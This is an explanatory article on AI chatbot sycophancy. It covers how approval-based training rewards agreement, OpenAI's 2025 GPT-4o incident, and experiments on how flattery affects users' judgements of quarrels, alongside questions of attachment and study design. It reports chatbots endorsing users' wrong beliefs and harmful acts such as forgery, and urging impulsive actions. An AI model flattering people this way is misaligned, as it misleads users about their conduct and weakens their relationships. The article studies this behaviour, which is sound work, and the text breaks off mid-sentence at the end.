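# Anthropomorphism, emotional attachment and the harms of AI flattery

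## How chatbots come to flatter, and who forms bonds with them

In AI research, sycophancy, or flattery, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or affirm a user more than the facts or a fair judgment warrant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce a reply to whatever a person types. Researchers first worried that sycophancy made chatbots less accurate, since a chatbot that accepts a user's wrong answer is a poor source of information. The worry has widened as people have begun to talk to chatbots about their quarrels and loneliness, and as some have come to treat a chatbot as a friend or partner.

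Dictionaries define a sycophant as someone who praises the powerful for personal gain. AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive, as Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, because they can rarely observe intent in a model. They use "sycophancy" to describe a pattern in the model's replies.

### Flattery, warmth and validation

Several harmless behaviors can look like sycophancy. Politeness is a courteous way of saying something. Warmth is a manner that conveys friendliness and good intent, whatever the answer contains. Empathy, in a chatbot's reply, is wording that acknowledges what the user feels. Validation means telling people that their feelings or views make sense, which may or may not be warranted.

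An invented case shows how these come apart. A man's sister missed his birthday dinner because of a night shift she had told him about weeks before. He sent her a message calling her selfish. He tells a chatbot that he is hurt, and asks whether he was right to send it. Here are four possible replies:

- "No. She told you about the shift weeks ago, so calling her selfish was unfair." This is a fair judgment, with no warmth and no notice of the hurt.
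- "It hurts when someone you love isn't at the table. But she had told you about the shift, so 'selfish' was unfair, and I'd apologise." This is warm, it validates the feeling, and the judgment is the same.
- "It hurts when someone you love isn't at the table. You were right to tell her, and it took courage." The warmth has not changed, but the reply now also validates the message, which the facts do not support. This is sycophancy.
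- "Yes, the message was justified." This is sycophancy too, without any warmth at all.

Agreement can also be correct. If the man then produced a text in which his sister admitted inventing the shift, a chatbot that changed its verdict would be following the evidence. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built a test around these distinctions. A simulated user pressures the chatbot over a ten-turn conversation, and an automated judge separately scores whether the answers follow the evidence and whether they acknowledge what the user shared. Eight widely used models tended to give in under sustained pressure. When the models were told to put accuracy first, their answers became cold and dismissive, which a test that measured only sycophancy would have recorded as an improvement.

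A reply can also be sycophantic without sounding flattering, so a reader who looks only for effusive praise will miss a good deal of agreement with the user's beliefs. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports ratings of 175 replies arranged in seven levels of sycophancy. On a scale from 0 to 4, overt flattery rose by about 0.83 points per level, while conformity to the user's beliefs rose by only 0.15.

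### Flattery where no answer is right

Early tests used questions with a known answer. For example, a user claims that Nice is the capital of France, and the tester checks whether the chatbot agrees. Most requests for personal advice have no such answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term social sycophancy for flattery aimed at the user's actions, perspective or self-image rather than at a factual claim. It is hard to spot in a single reply because there is no known answer to compare the reply with, and the chatbot has heard only one side of the story. A chatbot can even flatter users by disagreeing with them, since someone who writes that they think they did something wrong may be hoping to hear that they didn't.

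Researchers look for social sycophancy by comparing many chatbot answers with people's. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often eight models protected a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to maintain in company. On about 3,000 open questions about personal matters, the models offered emotional validation in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for human advisers. They accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90% of answers, compared with 60% for the advisers.

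Manners probably explain part of that gap. The human answers are often brusque, and a chatbot can comfort anxious people more often than strangers do without flattering them. Pulipaka and colleagues object that the test counts acknowledging a feeling as sycophancy even when the acknowledgement is warranted. Cheng and colleagues also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the top comment had found the writer at fault. The models cleared the writer in 42% of them on average. In one case, a visitor to a park without bins had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The forum's answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, called the visitor's intention to clean up commendable. The forum is not a moral authority, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but good manners alone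 don't explain why they cleared the writer so often.

### What researchers mean by the word

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and sorted the behaviours in them by whether the reply concerns the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it flatters openly or subtly. The table shows how many papers cover each behaviour, and one paper can count towards several.

| Target | Open | Through framing, omission or tone |
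|---|---|---|
| Position: checkable claims | Drops a correct answer in favour of the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a flawed premise (11) |
| Position: opinions and values | Adopts or endorses the user's stance (30) | Selects evidence or framing that favours it (16) |
| Person: traits and abilities | Praises the user's mind, character or work (12) | Defers to the user or lowers standards (1) |
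| Person: emotions | Endorses a reaction whether or not it is warranted (11) | Puts comfort ahead of unwelcome feedback (5) |

They then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). While 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, they agreed much less on what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean that all experts rated alike. Behaviour that favours the user's position scored about the same whether open (1.13) or implicit (1.20). Behaviour directed at the person scored 1.15 when open but 0.14, close to neutral, when implicit.

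As a result, tests of "sycophancy" can contradict each other. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which checks whether a model abandons a factual answer when the user objects, but the least sycophantic in the advice test by Cheng and colleagues. Soft deference and comfort at the expense of candour are plausibly what a lonely person hears most from a friendly chatbot, yet they are the behaviours that the fewest papers have studied and that experts are least inclined to call sycophantic. Much of the evidence on flattery therefore concerns other behaviours.

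### How training on approval rewards agreement

Standard training can produce a chatbot that flatters users, even if the developer doesn't intend it. A new language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate examples of good replies. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any reply by how well people would like it. The developer then has the chatbot write many replies and adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely. If the raters like agreement somewhat more than they should, the reward model learns to score agreeable replies too highly, and the final adjustment amplifies this bias.

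Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the idealised case, training turns the original model's probability of giving reply $y$ to message $x$ into

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is how hard the developer pushes toward high scores. Take a message that contains a false belief. If replies that endorse the belief score higher on average than replies that correct it, even gentle training makes endorsement more common. Suppose the original model endorses the belief 20% of the time, and endorsing replies all score exactly one point more than correcting ones. With $\beta = 1$ the share rises to about 40%, and with $\beta = 2$ to about 65%. So a small tilt in the scores can become a large one in behaviour, although a model that never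 endorses the belief in the first place leaves training nothing to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreeing with a user over correcting them. They took factual questions on which the user pushes toward a wrong answer, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring reply out of many increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, which were the majority.

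Researchers are less certain about how strongly human raters favour agreement than about the mechanism. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. They found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply a rater chose. Raters also favoured truthful replies. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of experts named preference training as the main cause of sycophancy.

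Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, complicate that consensus. In three large collections of human choices, they measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The differences were modest, at 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection from recruited annotators in five countries. This contrast fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply, but the two collections differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

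A chatbot's thumbs-up button works the same way, and it played a part in the best-known failure of this kind. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

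The checks before release failed because they, like the training, relied on user approval. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' verdict and released the update. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

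OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account it published on 2 May is still a company's description of its own mistake. It calls the diagnosis an early assessment and does not measure how much each change contributed. It also says that the chatbot's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

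### Who turns to chatbots for company

OpenAI wrote after the episode that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a census-representative survey of 2,028 UK adults. In the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Far more had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT (68%) than chatbots built for companionship (5%). Younger people were more likely to have sought company from AI, and heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely as others.

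Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users in the United States have significant emotional or social exchanges with AI. Kim (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that half of these users said talking to a chatbot makes them feel better when they are stressed or upset. For comparison, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a chatbot for any purpose in the past week. The British and American surveys asked different questions, so their figures do not show a trend, and they do not measure how many people have formed bonds with chatbots. The British third includes people who asked ChatGPT for comfort only once. The 4% who do so daily are a better guide to how many people might have formed an attachment, though even they may feel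 none.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined posts from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many posters found ChatGPT's praise merely irritating, but those dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought it out and described it as a support. Because the forum attracts enthusiasts and critics, its posts can't be used to estimate how common either response is, but they suggest that flattery and emotional need often occur in the same conversation. The question is whether seeing a chatbot as human-like, or growing attached to it, makes its flattery more harmful, and if so, how.

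## What it would mean for attachment to amplify flattery

Attachment is a bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort from a particular figure and feels distress at separation. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings, intentions or consciousness, to something that is not human. Either can occur without the other. A person may miss a chatbot while knowing that it is software, or suspect that it is conscious without feeling attached to it.

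Attachment amplifies flattery if it increases the total harm that flattery does. Take again the man who called his sister selfish, and suppose that he has grown attached to his chatbot. This could make its flattery more harmful in four ways:

- The same flattering answer may move him further than it would move a person with no bond, because he gives it the weight of a friend's opinion. This is moderation, the strictest form of amplification.
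- The chatbot may flatter him more. A model's reply depends on everything in the conversation so far, and his messages are affectionate and full of personal history.
- He may simply have more conversations in which flattery can occur.
- He may hear less disagreement from other people. If he spends the evening with the chatbot, no friend points out that his sister had warned him about her shift.

The same four possibilities exist for anthropomorphism. They need different evidence, and a study can find against one of them without touching the others.

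### Moderation in numbers

Suppose an experiment gives each participant either a flattering or a candid answer about a quarrel in which the participant was at fault. Everyone then rates the statement "I was right" from 1 to 7. Since they were all at fault, a higher rating can stand for harm. Let flattery equal 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for a candid one, and let attachment equal 1 for an attached person and 0 for anyone else. The standard model is

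$$\text{harm} = b_0 + b_1 \cdot \text{flattery} + b_2 \cdot \text{attachment} + b_3 \cdot (\text{flattery} \times \text{attachment})$$

Here $b_0$ is the average rating among unattached people who received the candid answer, and $b_1$ is how much flattery raises unattached people's ratings. The coefficient $b_2$ is the difference in average rating between attached and unattached people when both received the candid answer, so it reflects differences unrelated to flattery. The interaction coefficient, $b_3$, is how much more flattery raises the ratings of attached people than those of unattached people. Moderation means that $b_3$ is greater than zero.

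Some invented averages:

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Effect of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattached | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Attached | 4.0 | 5.8 | 1.8 |

So $b_0$ is 4.0, $b_1$ is 1.0, $b_2$ is 0 and $b_3$ is 0.8. Here $b_1$ is the effect of flattery on unattached participants, not on people in general. If half the participants are attached, the average effect is 1.4.

Interactions are hard to detect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, explains why. The average effect compares two halves of the sample, while the interaction compares four quarters, which doubles the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is only a quarter as large. The standard error shrinks with the square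 root of the sample size, so making up that factor of four takes 16 times the sample. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have a 10% chance of detecting that interaction, and an estimate of the interaction that reached statistical significance would on average be more than three times too large.

A null result can still be informative. With 800 people split evenly over the four cells, and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the ratings within each cell, the standard error of $b_3$ is $4 \times 1.5/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.21. Such an experiment would almost always detect an interaction of 0.8, but it would detect one of 0.3 only about three times in ten. If a tenth of the participants were attached, it would need nearly three times as many people for the same precision. A failure to find moderation in a general sample is therefore decent evidence against a large effect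 but weak evidence against a small one.

Whether attachment amplifies flattery's effect can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose flattery raises the share of people who refuse to apologise from 10% to 20% among the unattached, and from 20% to 40% among the attached. The share doubles in both groups, so the effect is the same when measured as a ratio. In percentage points, it is twice as large among the attached. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that when both factors affect the outcome, the effect must differ between groups on at least one of these scales. Percentage points are usually the better choice here because they show how many additional people are harmed.

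### How small effects add up

Even with $b_3$ at exactly zero, attached users can come to more harm. A rough formula for a month's harm is

$$\text{monthly harm} = n \times p \times e \times (1 - c)$$

where $n$ is the number of conversations about quarrels, $p$ is the share of them in which the chatbot flatters, $e$ is the effect of one flattering conversation, and $c$ is the share of that effect that other people later undo. Each of the four routes changes one of these factors.

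Suppose an unattached user has 2 such conversations a month, each about a different quarrel. The chatbot flatters the user in half of them, each time adding 1 point of unwarranted conviction, and friends undo half of that. The user ends the month with $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ points. An attached user who has 20 conversations, with the other numbers unchanged, ends the month with 5 points spread across the quarrels. That is ten times the harm, but an experiment that gave each user a single answer would find no difference, because any one answer affects both equally.

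Because the factors multiply, modest differences compound. If the chatbot flattered the attached user in 60% of conversations and friends undid only a quarter of the effect, the total would be 9 points. However, the formula assumes that every flattering conversation has the same effect, and people may get used to flattery. If the twentieth conversation has much less effect than the first, the gap will be smaller.

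### Selection and reverse causation

Attached users could also fare worse even if attachment has no effect. Under selection, people who are already distressed are more likely both to become attached to a chatbot and to come to harm. Suppose flattery moves distressed people by 1.9 points and everyone else by 0.9, whether or not they are attached. Suppose also that nine in ten attached people are distressed, compared with one in ten of the others. The average effect is then 1.8 points among attached people and 1.0 among the unattached, as in the table above. Attachment would still appear to amplify flattery if flattery were assigned at random, because attachment itself would not be.

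Selection can also mimic the effect of frequent use. A man whose marriage is breaking up may talk to a chatbot every evening, grow fond of it and be miserable, all because of the marriage. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey study that shares its title with Elon University's report, used an interaction term and found that the link between companionship use and low well-being was stronger among intensive users. This pattern could arise if more intensive companionship use did more harm, but also if the unhappiest people sought the most company. The study's interaction term also differs from the $b_3$ term above, which multiplies attachment by flattery.

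Causation could also run in reverse, from flattery to attachment. People warm to those who praise them, and Cheng and colleagues found that users trusted a flattering chatbot more and had a stronger intention to return to it. If researchers measure attachment only after months of use, the most flattered users may be both the most attached and the most convinced that they are right, even if attachment did nothing to convince them. Adjusting statistically for attachment can make matters worse. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (Bulbulia, 2024) explains that holding a variable fixed biases the estimate of a treatment's effect when the treatment causes that variable and the variable affects the outcome. Researchers therefore need to measure attachment before the flattery they are studying begins.

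The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If distressed people are simply more likely to become attached (selection), weakening the bond would leave them just as distressed. If flattery produces both the bond and the harm, the remedy is to reduce the flattery. But a bond created by flattery can also cause harm itself, by bringing the user back for more. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose a loop of this kind, in which a chatbot's validation strengthens both a false belief and the user's attachment, while growing isolation removes chances to check the belief with others. Statisticians can in principle divide an effect into the parts due to mediation (flattery works by creating attachment), interaction, both together, and neither. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* explains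 this method for clinical researchers.

### Three hard cases

Attachment can do harm even when there is no flattery to amplify. Some users are probably devoted to candid chatbots, since only 54.6% of participants who tried three chatbots in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. If such a user loses sleep over the chatbot or grieves when the company withdraws it, the regression captures that harm in $b_2$.

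Using a candid chatbot as the comparison also makes $b_3$ harder to interpret, because attachment may lend weight to whatever a chatbot says, including unwelcome truths. Suppose a candid answer brings attached people down to 3.2 while unattached people stay at 4.0, and a flattering answer takes both groups to 5.0. The interaction is again 0.8, yet flattery leaves attached people no more convinced than unattached people. The groups differ only in how much they benefit from candour. An experiment needs a further group that receives no advice to distinguish this case from the earlier example.

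Flattery has its full ordinary effect, $b_1$, on a user who feels nothing for a chatbot but trusts it as an impartial judge, and that effect may be large. Participants who talked to Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot described it as "objective" and "fair". In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), trust depended much more on how competent the chatbot seemed than on its warmth. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that as chatbots become commonplace, they may influence most people more through apparent impartiality and knowledge than through companionship. Seeing a chatbot as a friend could even protect a user a little, since people know that friends take sides, in which case $b_3$ would be negative. Researchers who measure attachment but not trust may attribute an effect of trust to attachment.

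The last case is a companion that tells the man he is the kindest person it knows, and that he was unfair to his sister. Whether this is flattery depends on the measure. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has people rate uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately, and this companion would score low on agreement and high on obsequiousness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who count only inappropriate agreement, would not count the verdict on the quarrel, though they might count the praise if the man's claim to be kind were false. The "I was right" rating probably depends on the verdict. The praise could inflate his opinion of himself, or it could keep him coming back to a chatbot that corrects him. An experiment that changes praise and agreement together can't show which of them did the harm.

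### Studies that could establish each route

To test whether attachment moderates the effect of flattery, researchers must assign flattering and candid answers at random. Bulbulia distinguishes two claims that such a study might support. The first is that an intervention works differently in different groups, as when churchgoing affects people born in Australia and people born in Egypt differently. The second is that two interventions together have an effect that they don't have separately. Assigning flattery at random to people whose attachment is already known can establish the first claim, which is enough to identify who needs protection. It cannot show that attachment causes the difference, because attached people differ in other ways.

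To show that, researchers must also assign something that produces attachment. Kirk and colleagues did this by having UK adults talk for four weeks to versions of a chatbot that were relationship-seeking to different degrees, for instance by claiming feelings or expressing investment in the user. The relationship-seeking versions increased attachment by only about 6 points on a 100-point measure of sadness when conversations ended, and the trial did not vary flattery separately. A full test would let the bond form with a candid chatbot, and then give half of each group a flattering answer. The test would have to be very large because the difference in attachment between the groups is so small.

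Testing whether models flatter attached users more is much cheaper, because it takes no human participants. Researchers can send a model the same question after different preceding texts and compare the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues preceded the question with a profile of the user, a conversation revealing a personality, a long neutral text, or nothing. The neutral text helps control for the possibility that length alone changes the answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) similarly compares models with and without information about the user. To test the effect of attachment, the preceding texts should state the same facts and differ only in whether the user expresses a bond. Researchers would then need to check chat logs to see how often attached people write that way.

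To measure the effect of more frequent conversations, a trial would need to randomly vary how much the chatbot seeks a relationship, let people use it as much as they like, and count the flattering answers they receive. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to talk every weekday, so their trial largely fixed the amount of use. A second trial could limit the number of conversations for half of a group of attached users. If the limit reduced the harm, the extra conversations were at least part of the cause.

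Loss of disagreement is the hardest of the four to study, because it happens away from the chatbot and probably takes months. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of the companion platform Character.AI twice, about a year apart. They asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey, so the answers can't show whether heavy chatbot use came before or after the loss of company. Hours of company are also a poor measure of disagreement, since a person may see friends daily and never mention a quarrel to them. A better study would ask participants from the start whom they had consulted about each quarrel and whether that person took the other side. It would also need a comparison group without the chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that an earlier trial had none, so the changes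 that trial recorded in loneliness and socialising might have happened without the chatbot.

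## What flattery does to users with no bond to the chatbot

Attachment can only amplify an effect that flattery already has. Several experiments measure that effect without attachment, which is $b_1$ in the regression model. Researchers recruit people online, have them use an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes and question them straight afterwards. Some participants may be fond of chatbots in general, but they have hardly had time to form a bond with this one.

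### How often models take the user's side

In March 2026 *Science* published Cheng and colleagues' study of social sycophancy, which included an experiment that was not in their 2025 preprint. They first sent three sets of messages to 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A language model then judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or proposed. The endorsement rate excludes replies that took no clear side.

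| Messages | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 open requests for advice | about 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had found at fault | 51% | 0%, by selection |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature | 47% | no comparison |

Cheng and colleagues' main reported figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points. If so, it is based partly on a set of posts chosen because people had condemned the writer, and partly on a set with no human answers.

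Many replies also took no side. In the median model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts clearly endorsed the act or declined to endorse it. If 47% of those were endorsements, a typical model openly endorsed roughly one such act in ten. That is still a high rate for acts like forgery and lying, and some of the neutral replies may have come across as approval.

### After a conversation about a quarrel

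Cheng and colleagues tested how endorsement affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. The forum had found the writer at fault, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each participant read either a reply that affirmed the writer's actions or a critical one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The flattering version of the chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

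Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how the average ratings after flattery differed from those after criticism.

| Experiment | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, 804 people | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, 801 people | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
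| Own conflict, live chat, 800 people | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three, and its effects are the smallest. Judging by the percentages, participants' average rating of being in the right was about 4.2 after a critical conversation and 5.2 after a flattering one. A chatbot's opinion probably counts for less in people's own quarrels because they know far more about them than about a story they have just read. The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and a warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to either rating.

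It is less clear how much of this is harmful. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think the writer should apologise. In the live chat, nobody knew who was at fault, and Cheng and colleagues had asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts. Some participants who became more certain they were in the right may have been correct.

The ratings also record what participants said they intended to do, and people often don't follow through. The closest these experiments came to measuring behaviour was asking participants to write a letter to the other person, which they didn't have to send. In the letter, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

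Participants rated the quality of the flattering replies 9–15% higher, trusted the flattering chatbot 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Flattery also made them less willing to make amends, and an exploratory analysis suggests this was partly because the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

Cheng and colleagues also checked whether flattery affected some kinds of people more than others. The main effects remained after they adjusted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. No personal trait significantly changed flattery's effect on trust, perceived quality or the intention to return, but its effect on people's judgement of the conflict varied. In the first experiment, flattery raised the sense of being right more among people with positive attitudes to AI (an interaction coefficient of 0.30). In the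 second, among people who thought the adviser objective, it raised the sense of being right more (0.72) and lowered willingness to repair the relationship more (−0.52).

The result for objectivity is hard to interpret because participants could judge the adviser only after reading its reply. People convinced by the flattery may have called the adviser objective for that reason. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. Their data support that, but don't show that everyone is equally susceptible, since samples of about 800 can miss modest differences between groups. The researchers also did not measure whether participants were attached to a chatbot.

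### Flattery compared with no advice

All three experiments compared a chatbot that approved of the user's actions with one that disapproved. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. If the critical chatbot persuaded people to apologise and the flattering one had no effect, the results could look the same. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. Researchers can avoid the problem by adding a group that gets no advice on the topic.

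*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people, on how sycophantic chatbots affect political opinions. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with the ordinary chatbot, one with a version instructed to validate their views, and one with a version instructed to question them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

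*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the flattering chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The ordinary chatbot did not make them significantly more extreme.

These figures give a rough idea of how much comparing a flattering chatbot with a critical one can inflate the measured effect of flattery. The gap between the flattering and disagreeable chatbots was 4.96 points, and flattery accounted for a little over half of it. If the same proportion held for Cheng and colleagues' live chat, flattery alone would have raised people's sense of being right by about 0.6 points rather than 1.04. This is only an illustration, because gun control and a quarrel with a sister are such different topics.

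Rathje and colleagues also found that talking to the flattering chatbot made participants more likely to rate themselves above average in intelligence, empathy and other desirable traits. Participants saw this chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. So people with no bond to a chatbot may have little reason to discount its agreement, because they don't notice that it is biased in their favor.

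### When an agreeable chatbot moderates people

The broadest test so far found the opposite of what most experts expected. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest, how much money to give to a stranger and what to forecast for the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one told to be more sycophantic, or went straight to the decision. If flattery entrenches people, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart after a chat.

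The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the choices of people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. The extra-sycophantic chatbot weakened this moderating effect, so flattery pushed people towards their first inclination. But even that version did not drive people significantly further apart than no chat. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% had predicted that using the AI would drive people apart.

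Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot's information outweighed its bias. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. Someone who leans towards a risky investment has probably already thought of the reasons for it, so a reply with five arguments in favour and three against may contain more new information against it than for it.

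This study is strong evidence against the idea that any agreeable chatbot leaves its users more entrenched. It measured incentivised choices instead of attitudes, covered many kinds of decision and had a proper control group. The ordinary chatbot was also about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models from eight companies. The moderating effect was no weaker on moral tasks than on others.

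Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot could discuss a well-defined problem whose terms everyone knew, but a chatbot asked about a quarrel gets only one side's account. If the man in the birthday example leaves out his sister's night shift, even a balanced chatbot cannot supply that fact. He also has more of his self-image at stake than someone choosing between investments. The size of flattery's effect on personal conflicts will remain uncertain until someone repeats the live-chat experiment with a group that gets no advice.

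### What users approve of

A user who enjoys flattery may come back for more even without an attachment to the chatbot. Naveed and Fain (2026) examined this in two everyday tasks in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They built four versions of one OpenAI model: an "objective" version told to put accuracy before agreement, two versions told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and a baseline with no such instructions. All four did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, final accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

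In the first task, 200 people discussed content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated the objective chatbot lower than the baseline for respect (by 0.78 points on a five-point scale), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52), but rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline. In the second task, 198 other people wrote two emails and revised them with the chatbot's feedback.

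The effects on what people thought and wrote were mostly null:

- Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions.
- Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, again without a significant difference.
- The emails improved slightly with every version, and their final quality did not differ significantly.

By contrast, participants lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot, compared with 3.6% with the baseline, although the overall test across the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. As in the political experiments, part of the difference between the flattering and objective chatbots seems to come from candour rather than flattery.

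With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed shifts as small as those that Rathje and colleagues found with more than a thousand participants. Its null results are evidence against large effects of flattery in short discussions and easy writing tasks, but only weak evidence against small ones. Naveed and Fain also could not separate agreement from tone, so the objective chatbot may have lost approval because of how it disagreed.

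The approval ratings help to explain why the studies' results seem to conflict on whether people like flattery. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and Rathje preferred a flattering chatbot to one that criticised or challenged them. But when Conlon and Schwardmann made an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Users seem to dislike contradiction more than they like extra praise, and ordinary chatbots may already agree with them about as much as they want.

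None of these studies can show what happens over months. Most participants had one short session, and Naveed and Fain's discussions averaged fewer than four exchanges, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one over three weeks. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. If so, regular users hear more flattery than participants did in a single session. But regular users also have time to notice the pattern, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment people who used AI at least weekly showed the larger moderating effect.

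### Why selected evidence persuades

Flattery can mislead a perfectly rational person who feels nothing for the chatbot. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how with a model of someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule:

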